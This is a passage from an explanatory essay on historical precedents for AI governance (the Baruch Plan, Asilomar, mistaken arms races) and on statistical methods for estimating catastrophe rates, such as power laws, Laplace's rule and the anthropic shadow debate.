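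Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, blamed the order of the steps in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He argued that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, since the United States didn't know how far their science had progressed or how much uranium they had. Under the plan, they would have to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. Critics also thought the dispute over the veto was pointless, because the only real penalty for breaking the treaty was war, which a veto could not prevent.

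Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the policymaking was muddled, but think that a better plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself in August 1945 to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and expected to be the only ones with it for years. Better drafting also could not have solved the problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack.

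If several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, a treaty designer can't learn from its failure which clause to change. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and they recommend studying how the officials formed their beliefs and made decisions rather than relying on the outcome. Seen this way, the episode is somewhat encouraging, because influential people in a country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world seriously considered giving it up. But their support was shallow, and by the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

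In 1946 the public had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities, but a future technology might do no visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. Governments also ran nuclear research, whereas companies lead in AI. In other ways, control was harder in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the two superpowers knew less about each other, and had more directly opposed interests, than the great powers of 2021.

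The lesson also depends on how long a period planners consider. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946, but *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that governments later agreed on test bans and on measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI campaign group ControlAI, adds the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which prepared the way for later cuts in their arsenals. But both sides had thousands of warheads by the time of SALT, so these agreements offer little reassurance to planners who think the first few years of a technology are the dangerous ones.

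### The Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They had planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but another scientist warned that this could create an infectious cancer, and Berg stopped. A year later, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine the DNA of any two organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts how quickly biologists reacted. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and everyone observed it. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and recommended safety rules. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of its funding, and other scientists followed them voluntarily.

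The dangers that prompted the Asilomar conference turned out to be practically nonexistent. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference says that experts disagree about whether the scientists could have known this at the time. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will sometimes stop promising research because of a danger nobody has demonstrated, but not that such a pause has ever prevented a catastrophe. The clearest benefit was that laboratories became generally more careful, which mattered because newcomers were entering the field without established safety habits.

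Grace wanted to know whether Asilomar shared the features that make preparations for advanced AI look unpromising. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had helped her identify six such features. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) applies the same list to Szilárd.

| Feature | Szilárd's efforts | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Yes | Partly, since biologists already had experience of mutants and dangerous microbes |
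| Few leading scientists are worried | Yes, for at least five years | No, several of the field's leaders organised the response |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The measures are useful only against this danger | Mostly | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety |
| There is little chance to learn and correct mistakes | Yes | Less so, since the rules loosened as evidence came in |
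| Action begins fifteen years or more ahead | Possibly, though the bomb came eleven years after the patent | No |

Asilomar went fairly smoothly, but it lacks several of the features that matter. Szilárd's efforts fit those features much better, but his early patent achieved little. Neither case is much evidence that preparations of this difficult kind can succeed.

Asilomar's reputation has still grown. When scientists and historians met there for its fiftieth anniversary, one person told Michigan Public (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and criticises its use as a model. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Grace found that the conference plausibly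 kept legislators from regulating the field, but this was a success only if the field was better off without regulation.

The scientists at Asilomar had advantages that AI companies would not have. They belonged to a small profession, depended on public money, and gave up some experiments for less than a year. A pause on advanced AI would require companies to forgo income and trust competitors in other countries to do the same.

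### Races with nobody on the other side

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a major effort because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) discusses this case alongside the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 analysts found that the Soviets had four, compared with about forty on the American side.

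Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, tells both stories in *Are you really in a race?* as a warning to people working on AI. He fears that they will rush to build powerful AI because they believe a rival is close behind, and will find out too late that they were wrong. He advises them to check whether the race is real and to be wary of secrecy, which kept doubts about the missile gap from being heard.

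One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The reader argued that the Soviet Union did look set to lead in rockets after it launched the first satellite, and that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a great effort. Belfield agreed that the scientists' early decisions were defensible. Another reader pointed out that Belfield had built his case on two examples of overestimating an enemy and mentioned underestimating one only in passing. Belfield conceded that two stories could not establish a pattern, and said he had meant only to offer a memorable cautionary tale.

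Planners have also made the opposite error of underestimating a rival. One American war plan from the 1940s assumed that the United States would probably be the only atomic power until 1956, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of its planners. Wohlstetter (1974) reviewed defence secretaries' annual forecasts to Congress and found that, after the missile gap, they regularly underestimated how many offensive weapons the Soviets would deploy. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that American officials spent the next three decades trying to close gaps that did not exist. Both could be partly right, because Wohlstetter was counting weapons while the Arms Control Association was considering the wider contest in technology and resources. Either way, planners have no basis for assuming that fears of a race are usually mistaken.

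Belfield also gives the scientists' lobbying more credit than Wellerstein does. If Einstein's letter made little difference to when the bomb arrived, the scientists behind it had less to regret than they thought. But scientists still mattered, since an Australian scientist was the emissary who convinced Bush.

The stronger warning is that people kept building weapons after they learned that their rival was not ahead. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb, when he heard in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who resigned for this reason. The United States also did not slow its missile programme in the early 1960s, after it learned that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles. Belfield uses the case of Soviet biological weapons to suggest that a large programme creates officials and industries with an interest in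 its survival. If that is right, governments should decide before they start a crash programme what evidence would lead them to end it, much as Alexander asked the swine flu committee to do.

With AI, a government may find it harder to learn what its rivals can do. The Bulletin cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a state could fake advances in AI fairly easily and provoke others into costly attempts to match them.

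### How well people have planned decades ahead

Szilárd and the biologists worried about fairly near dangers. Someone planning for a more distant one also needs to know whether people can foresee events decades away and do something useful about them. In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for past attempts to do this. He examined three forecasters closely enough to judge them.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and his equation is still in use. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to do good. Anyone who had trusted him and burned more coal to help humanity would probably have done harm. The main claim of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, was, as Sinick read it, that society would probably collapse by 2100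 if the use of resources kept growing exponentially. The book has a reputation for failed prophecies of doom, but Sinick thought it careful and found no important prediction that had failed, although a claim about 2100 has had little chance to fail. The mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis worse than the Great Depression, which had not happened by 2013. Sinick thought that Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and hardly changed his mind as evidence came in.

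The three cases suggest that forecasters predict physical mechanisms better than how people will respond, and that it helps to state conditions and to change one's mind. Sinick did not trust the results enough to draw these conclusions, and MIRI published them with a warning that they supported no confident conclusions. He had set several other cases aside after a first look. It was too hard to connect Cold War planning with how the Cold War ended, and it would have taken many hours to find out whether China's one-child policy had done good or harm. A development economist had told GiveWell that a think tank founded with Ford Foundation money seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, then helped India recover from its 1991 economic crisis. This would have been a striking success for long-range planning, but Sinick could find no one to confirm it.

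He also rejected Szilárd's patent as an example, because anyone could see that a huge release of energy might make a weapon and that the Nazis should not have it. Wellerstein, by contrast, thinks that people in 1934 had good reason to regard Szilárd as something of a crank, since the physics he needed was unknown. They are talking about different predictions. It was obvious that a chain reaction would have a military use if it was possible, but far from obvious that it was possible.

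### Rival precedents for AI

The precedent a planner chooses can largely determine what they recommend for AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, leaving people time to correct mistakes. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and would rather strengthen society's defences against many kinds of harm than restrict access to the technology.

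*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, begins with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower knew that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. The paper argues that a state which tries to dominate the world with superintelligent AI should likewise expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

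| Precedent | Likenesses to AI | Differences from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | It has uses in almost every industry, and organisations must change to benefit from it | It needed new wiring and machinery, while software can spread over existing networks. Electric motors could not help to invent better ones |
| Nuclear deterrence | Rival powers fear each other's lead, and the worst outcomes are catastrophic | Tests and missiles are easier to detect. A nuclear arsenal gains little value once it can survive an attack, and AI has no obvious limit of this kind |

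In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, object that people are adopting AI much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it. User numbers won't settle this disagreement. If AI systems took over much of the research that improves them, that would be a stronger reason to doubt the comparison, since this is the main way in which AI is unprecedented.

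The main objection to the deterrence precedent is that a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the rival succeeds and so must know how far the rival has got. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear thresholds.

A closer precedent may be the argument over attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Between 1945 and 1949 several American generals favoured using force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the government never attacked partly because it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. The public was also tired of war, and officials who thought the Soviets were years behind saw no urgency. A government considering a strike on large data centres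 could find them more easily than Stalin's laboratories, but it could misjudge the progress inside them just as badly and would have the same fear that a limited strike would start a general war.

People who want a treaty on AI have looked to the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a complete draft agreement and connects it to existing ones. Guerreschi hopes his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI can succeed by using a better treaty-making process. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any improvement in the process would have saved the original plan. If they are right, the coalition needs today's governments to have fewer reasons to refuse than Truman and Stalin had.

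Even the timing of the Baruch Plan's failure affects the lesson. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay from June 2026, describes negotiations that lasted until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. By that account, the diplomats ran out of time. But if the negotiations had been propaganda since 1946, more time would not have helped.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* uses a wider set of precedents and finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious warning for any treaty, but the base rate comes from a small class, since probably few technologies have met that description. The study presents non-proliferation rules for AI, modelled on the nuclear ones, as a possible foundation. It also considers an international monopoly like the one the consultants of 1946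 wanted.

The economist James Miller has collected precedents for thirteen separate risks from superintelligence. They can help planners imagine how each danger might unfold, but they can't show how often similar situations ended well, because each precedent was chosen to illustrate something going wrong. Ord (2022) suggests a sensible limit for all such comparisons when he advises readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn them of dangers they had not thought of, and not as a map.

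### Which cases get studied

Researchers mostly study famous cases, which became famous for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Wellerstein thinks writers on the atomic bomb emphasise Szilárd and Einstein because they make a good story. Scholars put more weight on institutions such as Vannevar Bush's research organisation and the system for screening scientific papers, which make less interesting reading.

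Planners can badly misjudge a base rate if they rely on well-known cases. Suppose that scientists raised 100 alarms about new technologies in the last century and 20 of them were justified. If historians wrote about 16 of the justified alarms and only 4 of the others, a planner who read all 20 histories would conclude that 80 per cent of such alarms are justified, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

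The historical record can also hide successes. People who quietly prevent a disaster leave few records, and those records may look like evidence of a false alarm. An engineer who fixed a dangerous design before anyone built it would probably not appear in any history. So a planner who finds few successes cannot tell whether prevention usually fails, people seldom attempt it, or the successes are just hard to see. The Center on Long-Term Risk found only six cases of private actors governing themselves to reduce a technological risk in circumstances somewhat like those of AI, including Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar.

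Researchers can reduce the problem by defining the class first and then looking for every case that fits, including obscure ones. AI Impacts began to do this with the six features in the table above, and assessed how well each case fitted before asking whether it had succeeded. But when last updated in 2017, its list contained only four examples: three efforts by Szilárd and a novel by H. G. Wells.

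Others have tried to get more of this history written. Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, has published lists of historical topics worth investigating. A consultancy called Rhyme was founded to do historical research for people in the field. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* gathers existing work for readers interested in AI and includes a long extract from Zaidi and Dafoe on the Baruch Plan.

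## What do the frequencies of past catastrophes say about future ones?

A historical estimate is a probability based on how often something has happened. To make one, a planner chooses a reference class, counts the events in it, divides by the length of the record, and converts the resulting rate into a probability for the period of interest. Most disagreement is about which events and years to count, and what to do when the record contains only one relevant event or none.

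### Counting catastrophes

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted disasters that killed a noticeable share of humanity. He took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Eighty-five events had killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people alive. Of these, 17 had killed at least 1 per cent within ten years: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 began after 1500, a rate of about two per century.

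A rate of two per century does not make a catastrophe certain in the next hundred years. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the formula is

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. For 0.02 a year over 100 years this is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent. Over a single decade it is 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that simple multiplication gives.

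For catastrophes that kill at least 10 per cent of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.002 a year, which means a 5 per cent chance over 25 years and about 18 per cent over a century. He extrapolated this rate from smaller catastrophes. His list has only two events this large, the Plague of Justinian, which began in 541, and the Black Death, which began in 1346. Two events in two thousand years would be half his rate, and a count that started in 1500 would include none.

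The counts also depend on death tolls that historians have partly guessed. Seven of the eleven catastrophes since 1500 killed between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent of humanity, barely enough to qualify. If historians had overstated every toll by a third, those seven would no longer qualify and the rate would fall by almost two thirds.

The estimated rate also depends on which years are counted. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again around 1850, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that the jumps reflect better record-keeping. Catastrophes have been rarer since about 1950. Nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, but only one did in the second half, and the number of wars on that scale fell from five to one. He attributes the decline to better food production and storage, which may last,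 and to American dominance, which could end.

No event since the Second World War has met his stricter standard of 1 per cent within ten years. This is weak evidence of progress, because at a rate of two catastrophes per century, an 80-year gap would occur by chance about one time in five.

### New technology and old causes

Steinhardt looks at what caused past catastrophes to answer the objection that modern technology has changed the world too much for these old rates to apply. Some were very large natural events, such as droughts. Others came from organisms that copied themselves and met no resistance, like the smallpox that reached Mexico in 1520, or from organised groups that wanted land, resources or power. These causes often combined. Famine helped to start the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and hunger and disease then killed many of its victims.

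Steinhardt argues that novelty alone should not raise an estimate much, because people have invented a great many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. A planner should ask whether a new technology has something in common with the causes of past catastrophes. Engineered pathogens, for example, would be new organisms that copy themselves, and nuclear weapons make the worst possible war worse. AI systems can copy themselves too, and developers may be able to train them to work together in very large groups. Steinhardt therefore took the 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe within 25 years, which comes from the historical record, and added 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement.

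His answer usefully tells planners what to look for, but the claim that no technology has caused a catastrophe depends partly on how he labelled the events. He filed the Second World War under wars, though bombers and artillery caused many of the deaths, and the Mexican smallpox under epidemics, though ships had carried it across the Atlantic. Technology contributed to several of the eleven catastrophes but was not the sole cause of any.

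### From small events to large ones

When large events are too rare to count, researchers often estimate their rate from smaller ones. They need an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger, and a common choice is a power law:

rate of events of size x or more = rate of events of size x₀ or more × (x₀ ÷ x)^α

The exponent α determines how fast the rate falls as the death toll rises. Steinhardt found that α = 1 fitted roughly, which means that events ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. With a rate of 0.02 a year for catastrophes that kill 1 per cent of humanity, the rate for those that kill 10 per cent is 0.02 × (1 ÷ 10)¹, or 0.002 a year.

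With so few events, other exponents fit too. The standard method of fitting a power law, applied to his 17 death tolls, gives about 1.4, and anything from roughly 0.8 to 2.1 is compatible with the data. The choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent α | Chance per century of an event killing at least 10% of humanity | Chance per century of an event killing at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27% | 8% |
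| 1.0 | 18% | 4% |
| 1.4 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 0.08% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 14 for the smaller catastrophe and about 100 for the larger one. The further a planner extrapolates, the more the answer depends on the exponent rather than on the past events.

A power law must also break down at some size. With α = 1, the formula gives a 2 per cent chance per century that everyone dies, but also a 1 per cent chance that twice the world's population dies. Real causes have limits that the formula leaves out. For example, a pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs short of new ones to infect. The law also fits smaller events poorly. It predicts about 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08 a year. Many events may have gone unrecorded, or the sizes may follow a lognormal curve, on which very large events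 are much rarer than a power law implies.

Other researchers have also assumed that deaths from a single hazard follow a particular distribution. Beard and colleagues report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism. Bagus assumed an exponential distribution for deaths in influenza pandemics, which makes extreme pandemics far less likely than a power law would. Beard and colleagues rate such simple models low for rigour, but value them because small research groups can use them easily.

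### The dispute over solar storms

Solar storms are a good test of extrapolation because scientists have measured many small ones. The Carrington event, a large storm in 1859, produced auroras as far south as Havana. A repeat could damage electricity grids over a wide area. A weaker storm in March 1989 brought down Québec's grid within 90 seconds.

In 2012 Peter Riley fitted a power law to recorded geomagnetic storms and estimated the chance of another Carrington event at 12 per cent per decade. David Roodman, who examined the estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected that Riley had assumed a power law from the start, and called the result "an unrepresentative extrapolation from history". Roodman preferred extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest observations to help estimate how quickly bigger events become rare.

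Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey was more concerned with how little anyone can learn from so few large storms. Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*, gives a simple formula for the uncertainty. If k events have occurred in τ years, the rate probably lies between

(√k − z/2)² ÷ τ and (√k + z/2)² ÷ τ

where z = 1 gives a range with about a 68 per cent chance of containing the true rate, and z = 2 gives about 95 per cent. Take the Carrington event as the only one of its size in the 153 years from 1859 to 2012. The best estimate is then about 6 per cent per decade, but the 68 per cent range runs from 1.6 to 14 per cent and the 95 per cent range from 0 to 23. Riley's 12 per cent falls inside both. As Beard and colleagues recount, Love compared his result with Riley's and concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly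 unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Later studies produced different estimates. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (2015) replaced the power law with a lognormal curve and still got 1.13 such storms per century, or about an 11 per cent chance per decade. Moriña, Serra and colleagues, in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm*, modelled the waiting times between storms and found that the typical wait grows exponentially with a storm's strength. This is much faster than under a power law, so their estimate was low.

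| Method | Chance of a Carrington-size storm per decade |
|---|---|
| Riley's power law | 12% |
| One event in 153 years, using Love's formula | 6% (68% range: 1.6 to 14%) |
| Lognormal curve | 11% (95% range: 4 to 21%) |
| Waiting times, from Moriña and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.9% |

Over a century, the lowest of these figures implies a chance of about 5 per cent and Riley's about 72 per cent.

The estimated chance of a "Carrington-size" storm also depends on how size is measured. Riley's 12 per cent refers to the disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field, while slides from a National Academies meeting give about 3 per cent per decade for an extreme storm as measured by the protons that reach the Earth. More data can also change the estimates. When Love extended the storm record from the 1950s back to the early 1900s, the estimated chance of powerful storms doubled, according to PreventionWeb's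 *The chance of storms just doubled*.

Riley and Love (2017) write in *Extreme geomagnetic storms* that their results depend crucially on the definition of the event, the statistical model, the fitting technique and the choice of data. They add that the Sun may be entering a quieter period, in which case their forecasts would be upper limits. If specialists with decades of measurements can't settle the rate of these storms to within a factor of ten, a planner should expect at least as much uncertainty in rates estimated from medieval death tolls.

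### A record with no event in it

Nobody used nuclear weapons in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. A simple count gives a rate of zero, but few people would conclude that nuclear war is impossible. Statisticians instead start from a belief about the rate, called a prior, and update it with each year that passes.

The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. It starts from a uniform prior, on which every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s events in n years, the chance of an event in the next year is

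(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event next year as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where s is the number of years with an event in a record of n years. With no events in 80 years, this is 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a popular alternative to the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (s + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1), which gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6 per cent. With only 80 years of evidence, the choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

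Statisticians can also estimate the highest annual chance that is reasonably consistent with the record. After n years without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 80, or about 3.8 per cent a year. If the true chance were higher, 80 years without an event would happen less than about 5 per cent of the time.

It is easy to go wrong when turning Laplace's 1.2 per cent into a probability for the next century. Someone who fixes the rate at 1 in 82 and applies it for 100 years gets 71 per cent. But the 1.2 per cent is an average over many possible rates, and every further year of peace would make the lower ones more believable. After one more quiet year the estimate falls to 1 in 83, then to 1 in 84, and so on. The chance of getting through the whole century is therefore

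81/82 × 82/83 × 83/84 × … × 180/181 = 81/181

or about 45 per cent. The chance of at least one use is 55 per cent. With the Jeffreys prior it is about 33 per cent.

All these calculations assume that the annual chance is constant, though unknown. They treat 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the same as 1995, and they ignore near misses. They also depend on the starting date. A record that began in 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, would contain one year of nuclear use in 81, and Laplace's rule would give 2 ÷ 83, or 2.4 per cent. A planner could reasonably leave 1945 out because only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, but that would mean considering the circumstances of each period as well as counting years.

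The 55 per cent covers any use in war, including a single bomb on a battlefield, so it is also not an estimate of existential risk. The record can't show how often a first use would grow into a war that ended civilisation.

### How long humanity has survived

The absence of a catastrophe is stronger evidence of low risk when the record is much longer. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this to set an upper bound on the combined risk from all natural causes, including any not yet discovered. If the annual chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is about e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, our ancestors would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower.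 At 1 in 87,000, they would have had a 10 per cent chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

If the record includes the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This limit is less reliable, because the genus survived while several of its species died out.

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The usual estimates of the extinction rate for mammals go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years.

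Past frequencies are harder to interpret for large volcanic eruptions. Published estimates of the interval between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from 17,000 to 1.1 million years. If the shorter interval is right, people must have lived through many of them. The most severe eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity. Steinhardt lists a possible 97 per cent fall in population. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and note that the genes of most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

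These limits hold only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. We can't learn how people behave once they have nuclear weapons from the two hundred thousand years when they had none. The same is true of engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

A long record of survival can be a poor guide to the future when a new threat appears, as the extinctions of other large mammals show. Steinhardt estimates that about 34 per cent of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4 per cent expected at the background rate. Human hunters spreading into new continents were probably the main cause, with a changing climate contributing. North America lost 57 of its 86 larger species, while Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, lost 7 of 136. Many of the lost species belonged to lineages that had survived for millions of years.

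The natural limit can still help with risks that are partly human-made. For example, air travel and crowded cities might let a natural disease spread further than it once could. Suppose someone puts the chance that such a disease will end humanity at 1 in 1,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that this would require modern conditions to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest limit. Anyone making that estimate then has to explain what could have raised the risk so much.

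They also suspect that human-made risks are now much larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. This comparison depends on Kennedy's guess and an assumed fraction, so it is much weaker evidence than the limit.

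### The anthropic shadow

Every risk estimate based on humanity's survival is open to the objection that people could not have observed anything else. If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to count asteroid impacts. This kind of distortion, which arises because only survivors can examine the evidence, is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes scientists underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters.

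Ćirković and colleagues illustrate how survival biases the historical record with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 2,000 planets like Earth, 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 100 of those. Of the 1,100 planets that still had inhabitants, 100 would have an eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, so survivors who relied on the frequency in their own records would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and for events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues recommend placing no confidence in estimates from history.

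The effect should be strongest where scientists rely on evidence from the Earth alone, so one remedy is to use evidence from beyond it. Astronomers can observe supernovae in other galaxies, which don't affect whether anyone on Earth is alive to see them. They can also search for asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's and count the craters that the same population of asteroids has left on the Moon.

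In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought dating enough lunar craters was beyond the technology of the time. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019) found a way to do it in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*. Large impacts throw up fresh rocks, which hold their heat through the lunar night better than the surrounding soil. The team used nine craters of known age to work out how this warmth fades as a crater ages, then estimated ages for 111 craters (Science News, *The moon's craters suggest Earth hasn't erased lots of past impacts*). They found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago. The ages and sizes of 38 craters on Earth closely matched the lunar pattern, which suggests that Earth's record is more complete than geologists had assumed.

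Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on “Earth and Moon impact flux increased”*, disputed this, arguing that the apparent increase on Earth has another explanation. But *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (2026) repeats the original finding, with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 4.7 for the increase. If the increase is real, the assumption of a constant rate is wrong even for asteroids, and an average over the last billion years would understate the present danger.

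The match between the crater records of the Earth and the Moon is mainly evidence about erosion. Most of the craters compared came from impacts that life could survive, so the anthropic shadow would hardly have hidden them. It could still have hidden much larger impacts.

### Does survival need a correction?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked whether the anthropic shadow could undermine their limit on the extinction rate. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case any species able to study its own past would find a long one. In their simplest model, a species could become capable of scientific observation by chance at any time. Even if this was extremely unlikely in any given year, the limits changed by less than a factor of two. This is because, if extinction were very common, most of the few species to reach science would have done so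 quickly and would therefore find a short past.

The limit fails only if science needs a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop, with practically no chance of arriving sooner. The paper describes this as implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

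Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows the true chance of an eruption and wants to know how few eruptions to expect in a survivor's past. But a scientist knows the number of past eruptions and wants to estimate the chance. For her, life's survival is also evidence, and it suggests that the chance is low.

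Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of quiet planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, and violent planets, where it is 1 in 2. Life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After 11 periods, some survivors find exactly one eruption in their past.

| | Quiet planets | Violent planets |
|---|---|---|
| Share that still have life | 39% | 0.14% |
| Share of the survivors with exactly one past eruption | 10% | 39% |
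| Share of all planets with life and exactly one past eruption | 3.9% | 0.05% |

Among planets with survivors, a single eruption is about four times as common on violent planets as on quiet ones, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But violent planets are about 280 times less likely to have any survivors. People who find one eruption in 11 periods are therefore about 72 times as likely to live on a quiet planet as on a violent one, so the frequency in their records is a good guide. The chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect this comparison, because it reduces the number of planets with one survived eruption by the same proportion in both groups.

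Thomas argues that people may treat their own survival as evidence even though they could not have observed the alternative. He compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out centenarians learns nothing about the diet from the fact that they all lived to 100, but one who picked the same people at random in their youth would learn a great deal. Thomas thinks our position resembles the second study. A Martian historian, whose existence never depended on volcanoes on Earth, could learn from the Earth's long survival that eruptions capable of ending life there are rare. People on Earth have the same facts, so they should reach the same conclusion.

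Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. He concedes that this is controversial, and some philosophers reject it. His case still seems stronger, because the alternative is to ignore a fact everyone involved knows. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, had also defended the simple frequency estimate, though its author was extremely uncertain.

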